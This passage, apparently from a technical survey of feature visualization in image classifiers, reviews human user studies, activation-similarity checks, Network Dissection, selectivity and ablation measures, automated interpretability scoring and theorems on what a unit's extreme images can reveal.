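Here p_o is the share of questions on which two people gave the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 70% of the questions and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.4. Average values in the study were at most 0.40, so personal judgement could still affect the answers considerably. People who saw the mixture answered more like those who saw only photographs, while people who saw only optimized images were relatively inconsistent with one another. Those who saw the mixture may therefore have relied mainly on the five photographs, although the study did not ask them.

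### Simple strategies that need no reference images

Participants without references were right 60% of the time, so the photographs themselves give away some answers. Zimmermann and colleagues tested four strategies that a person could follow without knowing anything about the unit:

- **Centre:** choose the copy whose patch is farther from the middle, because photographers tend to put the important object there.
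- **Main object:** choose the copy whose patch hides less of the most prominent object.
- **Contrast:** choose the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area, such as blue sky, measured by the standard deviation of the hidden pixels.
- **Saliency:** choose the copy whose patch hides the part that people are less likely to look at, according to a model that predicts eye movements.

The contrast strategy was right 63% of the time and the main-object strategy 63 ± 1%. The other two strategies did worse. People who saw the best reference images therefore did only about four percentage points better than a rule that compares the pixels under two patches.

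Even this small advantage depends on how one scores the main-object strategy. Three of the experimenters judged which patch hid less of the object. In 58 of the 180 photographs they could not settle on an answer, so the analysis used random choices for those. The 63% is the average of their individual scores, while a majority vote among them reached 70%, higher than crowd workers averaged with any kind of reference image. Comparing a vote with the average of single participants is somewhat unfair, because a vote removes some individual errors. Even so, much of the task can be solved by finding the main object.

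The experimenters also compared participants' individual choices with three of the strategies, leaving out the main-object strategy because so many of its answers were unclear. The saliency strategy matched participants' choices most closely. Many participants seem to have preferred the copy in which the eye-catching part remained visible, perhaps even when they had reference images.

### MACO's user study

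Fel and colleagues reused the task in 2023 to test whether images made with MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, help people more than images from the 2017 recipe. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: images from the 2017 recipe, MACO images with a transparency mask that fades out unimportant areas, MACO images without the mask, or no images. No condition used dataset examples.

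The units were class scores, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "cowboy boot", from VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants answered 57 questions, one for each of 19 classes in each network. Participants in the three conditions with images saw four optimized images per question.

In a 42-person pilot study with the original patch placement, participants who saw no reference images were still right 83% of the time. One patch usually covered the object and the other often covered the background, which made the answer obvious. In the main study, the experimenters therefore placed the second patch over an object of another class or a different part of the same object. Correct answers without reference images are a particular concern for class units, because participants in the 2021 study, which used units inside the network, were right only 60% of the time without them.

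Fel and colleagues plot the accuracy for each condition and report the comparisons as differences in log-odds. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3. The last column of the table converts each difference into the factor by which the odds increase.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
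|---|---|---|
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 (p < 0.0001) | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 (p < 0.0001) | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against the 2017 recipe | 0.43 (p = 0.005) | 1.5 |
| MACO without mask, against the 2017 recipe | 0.66 (p < 0.0001) | 1.9 |
| 2017 recipe, against no images | about 0.26 (not significant) | 1.3 |

The value in the last row is calculated from the others (0.69 − 0.43). If people without images were right 60% of the time, for example, these factors would raise accuracy to about 66% with the 2017 recipe, 75% with masked MACO images and 79% with unmasked ones. The mask did not help, and the difference between the two MACO conditions was not significant.

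Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models and that the 2017 recipe does not. The evidence for MACO's advantage is good, but the claim about the older recipe is too strong. In the 2021 study, the rise from 60% to 67% is a log-odds difference of about 0.30, close to the 0.26 here. The older images may therefore have given a similar small benefit in both studies, though it was statistically significant in only one. Participants found the vision transformer the hardest network, but a statistical model that let the effect of the images vary between networks fitted no better than a simpler one, so there is no clear sign that MACO's advantage was larger on newer networks.

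Using class units also changes what the task measures. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the optimized image can look for broccoli in the photograph, and the word "broccoli" would have been as useful. MACO's success shows that its images are easier to recognize, but it is weaker evidence that they show which part of the broccoli the network relies on. The questions with two patches on the same object do test this to some extent.

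### Later versions of the task

VITAL's second user study follows the same protocol, and every method scored between 87% and 100%. Görgün and colleagues do not report a condition without reference images. For the class units, MACO's pilot suggests that guessing could account for a large part of those scores, depending on where the patches lay. The scores can still be used to compare methods, because guessing should help them all about equally, but they do not show how much any of the images helped.

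In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues returned to the task of choosing between two photographs. They summarize the earlier work as showing that optimized images help, but no more than photographs do.

Colin and colleagues score their 2026 clicking task by comparing each click with a heat map from RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. The score depends on p, the share of the heat map with values no higher than the value at the clicked point, and on p_μ, the same share for the map's average value:

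- if p < p_μ, the score is 0.5 · p / p_μ
- otherwise, it is 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ)

For example, if p_μ is 0.7, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. A score of 0.5 means an average location, whether the feature is active in one small spot or across the whole image. The median score was 0.86 for an ordinary classifier trained with labels and 0.71 for DINOv2.

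Clicking avoids the problem of where to put a second patch, but people could still score above 0.5 by clicking on the main object. The heat map is also only an estimate of what matters, so Colin and colleagues scored the clicks against a different attribution method as well. The broad order of the models stayed the same.

### Why the differences might be so small

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that optimized images give no more causal understanding than simpler alternatives. Several features of the task could have hidden a benefit, so their data support a more cautious conclusion, that the experiment did not detect one.

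One limitation is the patch, whose fixed size and shape, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, restrict how precisely it can cover the part that matters. In a photograph of a whole dog, a patch that covers 16% of the image may hide both the eyes and the snout. If the other patch lies on grass, someone who believes that the unit responds to dogs' faces will answer correctly, and so will someone who knows that it responds to eyes. Optimized images are supposed to help people tell these two hypotheses apart, but a question of this kind cannot show whether they do. A better test would use small patches, one on the suspected cause and one on something that usually accompanies it.

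In some questions, the two patches also had similar effects on the unit's activation. If the uncovered photograph activates a unit at 10, the two patches in one question might reduce this to 9 and 2, and those in another to 9 and 8. The difference varied widely between questions, and people tended to do better when it was larger. This trend was clearer for units from the pooling branch of the modules than for the others.

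Accuracy also depends on which units are tested. For most units it was close to chance or just above it, and for unit 430 of mixed3b it was clearly below chance. Accuracy was among the highest for unit 743 of mixed5a, which seems to respond to yellow and black together, a combination that is easy to see in both the reference and query images. Polysemantic units may have made the task harder, since the references can show one trigger while the query photograph contains another. *Sparks of Explainability* questions whether single units should be tested at all and proposes repeating the MACO study with directions found by CRAFT, a method that breaks down a layer's activations into recurring concepts.

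The blurred condition gives the best reason to suspect that the task itself limits the scores. Its reference photographs were sharp only in the most important patch, which showed participants where to look. If this information doesn't raise the score above that of ordinary photographs, a more precise optimized image might not raise it either. However, people may also have found the blurred photographs hard to use, or the sharp patch may have been too large to narrow down the cause.

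The main limitation of this experiment as a test of the advice to combine methods is that participants only looked at nine pictures and answered within seconds. A researcher who suspects from an optimized image that a unit responds to fur can search for photographs of fur without an animal, cover the fur in a photograph, or measure the activation directly. The mixed condition tested whether seeing both kinds of image at once improves a quick judgement, but not whether one kind gives researchers ideas for useful experiments with the other.

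## Measurements on the network itself

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, and their scores depend on how well participants use what they see. A computer can compare activations directly, in every layer and over a whole dataset. Researchers can then check whether a network processes optimized images in the same way as photographs. They can also measure properties of a unit that no image could show, such as how often it fails to activate when the feature it supposedly detects is present.

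### Activations in the earlier layers

An image optimized for the class "cat" gets a high cat score, but the score is only the last step of a long computation. If the network computes this score the same way it does for a photograph of a cat, the image should also activate the units for paws and fur in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They used class scores rather than channels inside the network because it is clear what a class score should respond to.

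An image's activations in one layer form a list of numbers. Geirhos and colleagues compared the lists for two images with Spearman's correlation, which ranks the values in each list and measures how well the rankings agree. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It uses only the order of the values, so an optimized image does not score lower merely because it causes larger activations.

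They computed three averages for each layer:

- s_same compares two photographs of the same class.
- s_diff compares photographs of two different classes.
- s_opt compares a photograph with an optimized image for the same class.

They then rescaled s_opt so that the other two averages became the ends of the scale:

n = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

The value of n is 1 if the optimized images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if the optimized images resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if s_same were 0.40, s_diff 0.20 and s_opt 0.25, n would be 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

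Comparing every class would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, partly because the largest layer has 802,816 activations. So Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten optimized images for each with the 2017 method, and compared a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

In about the first two thirds of the layers, n was close to 0. In many of these layers, photographs of a class were no more similar to the class's optimized images than to photographs of unrelated things. Similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

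Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images." The rise in similarity in the last layers does little to weaken this conclusion. The optimization maximizes a score that the network computes from those layers, so some similarity there is almost guaranteed. The low similarity in earlier layers is harder to interpret.

The value of n is hard to interpret in the first layers because they respond to edges and colours, which differ little between classes. If s_same were 0.32 and s_diff 0.30, raising s_opt from 0.30 to just 0.31 would raise n from 0 to 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues left out layers where s_same and s_diff differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve over neighbouring layers. They also accept that an optimized image may differ from photographs in its low-level features. Their argument therefore relies mainly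 on the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects.

Even there, an accurate image could get a low value. Photographs of dogs activate units for snouts, fur and grass. If a unit responds only to eyes, supporters of optimization want an image that shows only eyes, but that image will leave most of those other units inactive. This objection is weaker for a class score, which probably depends on many parts of the animal, but it would matter if someone applied the check to channels inside the network. It would also help to test unusual images that clearly show the class, such as a drawing of a dog or a dog cut out from its background. If these also scored near 0, the check would be too strict.

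The result also covers only ten classes, one network and one recipe. People who saw optimized images of InceptionV1's channels predicted better than chance which photograph would activate a channel, so those images contain some information about how the network processes photographs. The check supports the narrower claim that the 2017 method can produce a high class score through early and middle activations that are largely unlike those for photographs. We therefore can't assume that a feature seen in such an image also raises the score in photographs. The paper's practical advice is closer to this claim than to its strong conclusion. It recommends using optimized images to explore but not to confirm, and always with dataset examples and other methods.

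A high value of n would not prove that an image is a good explanation either. A photograph of a dog would score about 1, because photographs define the top of the scale, but it would not show which part of the dog matters. Geirhos and colleagues compare the check to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but can't show that a patient is healthy.

They ask anyone who proposes a new method to run the check. The nearest equivalent among the methods described earlier is MACO's plausibility score. It also uses intermediate activations but has no counterpart to s_diff, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images are closer to their own class than unrelated photographs are. VITAL is designed to match the activations of photographs, so it should do well on the check, and a good result would prove little.

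### Stronger than natural images

Optimized images activated the channels of InceptionV1 about ten times as strongly as the best photographs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reports a similar effect in TRIBE v2, a model of the human brain. The model takes activations from V-JEPA 2, a transformer trained on video, and predicts the activity a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex.

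Bladon and Bent optimized still images for seven visual regions, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. They maximized the average predicted activity in the target region minus the average in the rest of the cortex, because maximizing the target alone tended to raise activity in many regions. They used the Fourier basis from the 2017 method but no learned prior, because a prior might have added a face by itself. The table gives the predicted activity for the face area, with 0 as the average level.

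| Image | Predicted activity of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimized image | 0.339 |

The optimized image reached about four times the value of the photograph. But Bladon and Bent tried only one photograph, and a search through thousands of portraits would probably find one with a higher value. They also measured only the model's prediction and did not record anyone's brain activity.

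The images for the face area contained eyes, noses and mouths, so an image can produce a stronger response than any natural image and still show roughly the right thing. But the most face-like image was not the one with the highest predicted activity. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the value hardly changed (0.343), but a fine, unnatural texture appeared over the face. For a region that responds to scenes and buildings, the optimization produced only parallel lines, with no recognizable place.

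In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues tested the effect on living neurons in monkeys, and Walker and colleagues did so in mice. Each team trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in the animals' visual cortex, optimized images on the network, and then showed those images to the animals. The images could drive neurons more strongly than the natural images used for comparison. Responses beyond the natural range therefore occur in brains as well as in artificial networks. An optimized image might cause them by showing a feature in an unusually pure form or by exploiting a response that natural images never produce. The strength of the activation isn't enough to tell which.

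### Overlap with marked regions

Other measurements use no optimized images and describe a unit's behaviour over a whole dataset. Network Dissection, the automatic labelling method mentioned earlier, is one of the best known. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built a dataset for it called Broden, in which most images have labels for individual pixels. The labels cover 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes.

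For each unit, the program finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It enlarges the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the area above the threshold. Then it compares this area with the area that carries a given label, such as "dog":

IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one of the areas)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and both counts are totals over the dataset. The program computes the IoU for every concept and labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

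Suppose a unit's marked areas contain 10,000 pixels, the areas labelled "dog" contain 40,000, and 4,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 10,000 + 40,000 − 4,000 = 46,000 pixels, and the IoU is 4,000 / 46,000 ≈ 0.087. The unit counts as a dog detector, although 60% of its marked area lies outside dogs and it misses 90% of the dog pixels. With an overlap of only 2,000 pixels, the IoU would be about 0.042, and the unit would still just qualify for the label. Neither an optimized image nor the top photographs can reveal the misses, because both show only what activates the unit. The label alone doesn't show them either, so the score should be reported with it.

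Bau and colleagues tested the labels on a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes. They asked people whether each label described the image patches that most activated its unit, using only units that people could interpret consistently. In the last convolutional layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early units respond to. If a unit's feature is missing from Broden, the unit gets a low score even if a person would easily understand it.

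Because the method needs no human judge, it can test claims about thousands of units. Earlier researchers had claimed, for example, that single units are no more interpretable than random directions. Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and applied a random rotation, which replaces each channel with a weighted combination of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it before the next layer leaves the network's output exactly the same. Yet it reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. This measurement supports the impression of Olah and colleagues that random directions are interpretable less often than single units, at least for concepts that Broden includes.

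### How selective an "object detector" is

A label such as "lamp detector" suggests that the unit is active when the image contains a lamp and inactive otherwise. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether any units behave this way. The study measured 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, and compared several measures of how selective a unit is.

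A common measure is precision, the share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belong to one class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. Another measure, class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), compares the unit's average activation for a class, μ_A, with its average for all other images, μ_other:

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

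Gale and colleagues preferred measures that count both kinds of error. At a given threshold, the hit rate is the share of a class's images that activate the unit above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do so. They also computed

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

and used the class and threshold that gave the highest value.

These measures can give very different results for the same unit. Suppose a unit is tested on 700 photographs of lamps and 720,000 of other things, and 50 of its top 60 images show lamps. Its precision is 0.83, so it is a lamp detector by the earlier definition. But with a threshold just below those 60 images, it detects only 50 of the 700 lamps, a hit rate of 7%. Lowering the threshold until it detects 560 lamps raises the hit rate to 80%, but might also let in 72,000 other photographs, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The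 informedness would then be 0.70, which sounds high, even though more than 99% of the images above the threshold would show no lamp.

CCMAS can also mislead because it can be high for a unit that responds to only a few images of a class. If a unit has an activation of 9 for one lamp image in ten and 0 for the rest, its average for lamps is 0.9. If its average for other images is 0.1, its CCMAS is 0.8 / 1.0 = 0.8.

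In the actual networks, precision and CCMAS gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. Even the most selective units in AlexNet had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. So did units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers, using Network Dissection, had described as object detectors. Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

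That conclusion depends on what counts as an object. The test measures whether a unit separates one class in the dataset from all the others, and ImageNet has 120 classes of dog. A unit that responded perfectly to every dog would give false alarms for the other 119 when the target was a single breed. The results are good evidence against treating a hidden unit as a classifier for one class, but not against the existence of units that detect fur, wheels or dogs in general.

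Measurements on the network also show how much an optimized image leaves out. An image optimized for one unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer looks like a lighthouse, which suggests that lighthouses activate the unit strongly. But the image doesn't show how many photographs of lighthouses leave the unit inactive, or how many photographs of other things activate it. Dataset examples from the whole range of activations would help find the other things that activate the unit, but finding the lighthouses that don't requires starting with a set of lighthouse photographs.

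### Switching units off

A unit may respond reliably to one thing but have little influence on the network's output. Researchers test this influence by ablation, which means switching a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero for every image, and measuring how the network's accuracy changes. According to Gale and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that units with a high CCMAS were not especially important to their networks' performance. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or finding the images that activate them most, "may be misleading". If CCMAS overstates selectivity, however, some of the units in that comparison may not have been very selective.

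Overall accuracy can also hide a selective unit's large effect on a single class. Suppose that removing one unit from a network with 1,000 equally common classes reduces only the accuracy for "ski", from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy then falls by just 0.04 percentage points. Bau and colleagues measured the effect on each class separately in a 2020 study of a scene-classification network. Removing the few units that mattered most for one scene, such as a ski resort, greatly reduced the accuracy for that scene but had little effect on the others.

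Ablation also has limits. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would. Setting a unit to zero can also produce combinations of activations that no photograph causes, so part of a drop in accuracy may come from the unnatural combination and not from the missing feature. A drop in accuracy shows that the network uses a unit, but not what the unit responds to. An optimized image or a set of photographs can suggest what it responds to, and ablation can then show which decisions depend on it.

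### A program that takes the test for people

Overlap scores and error rates measure how well a unit matches a named concept, whereas the experiments on people measured whether someone could predict the unit's behaviour. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated those experiments in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) comes from a program that chooses between two query photographs, as the participants did.

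The program uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each query image q, it computes the average similarity s to the nine strongly activating reference images, E⁺, and to the nine weakly activating ones, E⁻. The difference between the two averages indicates which group the image resembles more:

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The program then compares this difference for the query image with the high activation, q⁺, and the one with the low activation, q⁻. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

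p = σ( [ Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) ] / α )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The MIS is the average of p over 20 questions about the unit. The constant α is the only number that the researchers fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units with human scores, and its value is 0.16. (The paper prints α as a multiplier, but similarities of this kind lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could not produce the scores near 0.99 that it reports. Dividing can.)

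For example, suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.55 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, and q⁻ has 0.32 and 0.42. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.25, Δ(q⁻) is −0.10, and their difference is 0.35. Dividing by 0.16 gives about 2.19, and p is about 0.90.

The researchers compared the score with the human answers in the IMI dataset, from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues. The correlation between the MIS and human accuracy was 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for averages over whole networks. Each unit had only about 30 human answers, and the researchers estimate that the resulting noise limits the single-unit correlation to about 0.82. The single-unit correlation also depended heavily on the similarity model, and was only about 0.5 with LPIPS, an older model based on AlexNet. This fits *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological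 Neural Systems* (2023), in which a score based on LPIPS agreed with people in the early layers of a ResNet50.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on previously untested units. In GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then gave 236 people the usual task. People did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring units. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the predictions were made before people were tested on these units.

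These results come from tests with photographs as references. For optimized images, the researchers report a correlation of 0.95 between whole-network averages. This suggests that the same program can imitate people who see such images, but it doesn't show that the program can identify the individual units for which the images are helpful.

Without human participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that paying people to do this would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score of a model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) scored highest. Most of the variation between models came from their least interpretable units, since the best units scored about equally well in every model. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between about −0.5 and −0.6. The 2023 study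 had found only that larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand.

The same tendency appeared within a single network during training. A ResNet-50's average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the training data, then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colours, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones. They also found higher scores in wider layers, which fits the expectation that polysemantic units are less common when a layer has more units.

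Bau and colleagues had found almost the opposite order of architectures, with the most concepts in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The two studies measured different things. Network Dissection counted the different concepts that had a detector in the last convolutional layer, and a wide layer can have many detectors even if most of its units are obscure. The MIS averages over nearly all units, so each obscure unit lowers the score. Colin and colleagues found no correlation between performance and human understanding in their vision transformers, although people understood features better in models that grouped images into broad categories as people do. They used different features and tasks, so their finding doesn't contradict the 2024 result, but it makes a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability less certain.

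The score also has the weaknesses of the task it imitates. Because Δ(q⁻) is part of the formula, the program can choose correctly when the low query image merely resembles the weakly activating references, just as people can answer by elimination. It can also rely on scenery that the photographs share, so a unit can get a high score even when its top photographs suggest the wrong cause. The researchers warn that networks trained to maximize the score could score well and still be hard for people to understand.

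## What a function's maximum can and cannot prove

Experiments cover only particular units and particular recipes, so a better recipe may always do better. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also studied the question mathematically. They imagine a perfect visualization, which finds the exact images that activate a unit most and least, and ask what it would reveal about the unit's activation on all other images. On their conference poster, they answer the question "How much can you predict about a complex function from knowing its arg max?" with "Not much".

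### The idealized visualization

In the theory, an image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1. For InceptionV1, d is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. A unit is a function f that gives every such image an activation, also between 0 and 1. The visualization consists of four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_min is the image with the lowest activation, f_min, and x_max is the image with the highest activation, f_max. Understanding the unit means being able to predict f(x) for any other image x. A decoder, D, is any rule, crude or sophisticated, that turns these four items into predictions. Its error is the largest gap between the true and predicted activation on any image, written ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞.

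This favors feature visualization, because real gradient ascent finds only a nearby peak and papers rarely print the activations. But it is also demanding, because "any image" includes static that no camera would produce. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people may mean other things by "understanding", but the experiments on people also measured understanding by prediction.

### Two units with the same extremes

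An invented example with one-pixel images shows the problem. Let x be the pixel's brightness, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The graph of unit f joins the points (0, 0), (0.9, 0.05) and (1, 1) with straight lines, and the graph of unit g does the same with (0, 0), (0.1, 0.95) and (1, 1).

| Brightness x | Activation of f | Activation of g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
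| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit f hardly responds until the pixel is almost white, while unit g responds to any pixel that isn't almost black. A perfect visualization is the same for both: a black pixel with activation 0 and a white pixel with activation 1. Someone who sees only this visualization has to make the same prediction for both units. At x = 0.5, the best compromise is to predict an activation of 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.47 for each unit. Similarly, a unit that responds only to a whole coat of fur and a unit that responds to the slightest trace of it could have the same optimized image.

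### The proposition and the two theorems

Proposition 1 describes a prediction that anyone can make without looking at the images, which is to guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation every time. For every unit f, this guess is wrong by at most half the range:

‖f − (f_min + f_max)/2‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

If a unit's activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, a constant guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.3.

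By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder D and every unit f, there is a unit f′ of the same kind with the same visualization, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

"Of the same kind" means that f′ belongs to the same class of functions as f, so knowing the class does not help tell f and f′ apart. The theorem covers several classes, including neural networks.

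The proof uses a more extreme version of f and g. One function stays at its lowest value until halfway between x_min and x_max and then climbs to the top. The other climbs at once and reaches the top by the halfway point. There, the two differ by the whole range, so a single prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. (These functions have their lowest or highest value at many points, so Φ has to report just one of these. In the example, each extreme occurs at only one point, and the error falls only slightly short of the bound.)

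Theorem 2 is about an easier question, whether f(x) is closer to f_min or to f_max. Let m be the midpoint between them, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then for every D and f there is again an f′ of the same kind with the same visualization and

‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ ≥ 1[f_max ≠ f_min]

Unless the unit is constant, the decoder therefore puts at least one image on the wrong side of the midpoint.

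Both theorems concern the image with the worst prediction, so they do not rule out good predictions for most images. A decoder can also be right about a particular unit f, but it is then wrong about f′, and the visualization does not show which of the two units the person is looking at.

### Which assumptions help

Geirhos and colleagues worked through ten classes of functions, from no assumptions to very strong ones. For each class, they asked whether the visualization is enough to predict the activation exactly, to predict it approximately, or to tell whether it is closer to the function's minimum or maximum. The answers for exact and approximate prediction are the same for every class, so the table combines them.

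| What someone knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation? | Can they tell which extreme it is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is part of a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (brighter pixels never lower it, or never raise it) | No | No |
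| It is convex (it only curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The two classes of function for which the answer is a clear "yes" are trivial. A constant unit always has the same value, and an affine function of one variable is a straight line, which two points determine.

In the row for trained networks, a network counts as trained if it has the lowest possible average loss on some distribution of data, and the distribution can be anything. The proof uses data for which the counterexample is the correct answer. Training alone therefore doesn't rule out such counterexamples, but the result doesn't show whether training on ImageNet produces them.

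For convex functions, Theorem 3 guarantees only that the error is at least a quarter of the range. A convex function can't rise above the straight line between its extremes, which rules out g. The error can still be larger. Unit f and the straight line y = x are both convex and have the same extremes. At x = 0.9, their values are 0.05 and 0.9, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.425 for one of them.

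Affine functions of several inputs are surprisingly hard too. Consider two units that respond to images with two pixels, p and q:

A = 0.9p − 0.1q + 0.1

B = 0.1p − 0.9q + 0.9

Functions A and B both have their highest activation, 1, when p is white and q is black, and their lowest, 0, when the colours are reversed. But for two white pixels, A is 0.9 and B is 0.1. The visualization shows which way each pixel should change, but not how much each one matters. Geirhos and colleagues prove this only for two inputs, and only when each extreme image has one black and one white pixel. They state that the function can be recovered exactly when one extreme is the all-black image. But 0.9p + 0.1q and 0.1p + 0.9q both have their minimum, 0, for two black pixels and their maximum, 1, for two white ones, so the extremes don't determine the function in that case either.

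A regularizer could help here, as Geirhos and colleagues note. If pixel values can be negative and the optimization includes an L2 penalty, the best image for an affine unit is proportional to the unit's weights. For unit A, the two pixel values would be in the ratio 0.9 to −0.1, which shows that p matters more. A penalty can therefore add information as well as distort the image, although units deep inside a network are not affine.

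The partial exception is for units that change slowly. A limit L on the slope means that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖∞

where ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change in any single pixel value. In the one-pixel example, the activation has to rise from 0 to 1 between black and white. If L = 1, only a straight line can do this, and the visualization reveals everything. If L = 1.1, the activation at x = 0.5 must be between 0.45 and 0.55, and the right guess at each brightness is never wrong by more than 0.05. If L is 2 or more, the unit can complete its whole climb within half the distance, and the guaranteed error is again half the range.

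Ordinary classifiers are probably far too steep to benefit. Suppose a barely visible change of 4/255 in the pixel values raises a class probability from 0.1 to 0.9, as an adversarial example might. Then L is at least 0.8 × 255/4 = 51. Geirhos and colleagues note that networks with a lower L also tend to resist adversarial examples better. A lower L might therefore be another reason, besides less noise, why optimized images helped people more on the ResNet-50 trained for such resistance.

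### What dataset examples add

A single measurement at x = 0.5 is enough to tell f from g. Photographs from the middle of the activation range can provide such measurements, but the two extremes can't. This is a mathematical reason to combine optimized images with dataset examples.

However, the photographs need to be shown with their activations. Both f and g increase with brightness, so they rank any set of images in the same order and have the same top nine photographs. If the dataset contains eleven images with brightness 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, only one activates f above half its maximum, while ten activate g above half its maximum. Readers couldn't see this difference from the top photographs alone.

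A finite set of measurements, even numerical ones, cannot determine a function's values between the measured points. Suppose a third unit, h, matches f at all eleven brightness values but rises to 0.95 at x = 0.55 and falls back before 0.6. Its extremes are still the same as those of f. More measurements make the gaps narrower, but another function can always have a peak inside one of them. Geirhos and colleagues say that their theorems extend to top dataset examples because two simple functions can share their top five or ten images and still differ on inputs close to those images.

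Knowing that the slope never exceeds 10 would exclude h, whose slope exceeds 18, and 101 evenly spaced measurements would then determine the activation everywhere to within 0.05. But covering all possible images this densely is impossible, because it would take every combination of 101 levels for each of 150,528 pixel values, or 101^150,528 measurements.

Guarantees become feasible when the question is narrower. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider whether a model's output changes by at least ε when one input feature shifts by up to δ. Their test evaluates the model at n random points. It never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

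1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations detect the effect 92% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test for ten features at once needs about 20,000 evaluations, and this requirement grows exponentially with the number of features.

Another option is to make a claim about most photographs instead of every possible image. If someone correctly predicts a unit's behaviour on 300 randomly chosen photographs, they are probably wrong on no more than about 1% of photographs from the same source, because a higher error rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This holds for any unit, including h, but the photographs must be chosen at random, not taken from the top of a ranking. The predictions could still fail on rare photographs or on other kinds of images.

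### Whether trained networks are better behaved

These are worst-case results. For every unit, some other unit would mislead the observer, but ordinary training might rarely produce such a unit.

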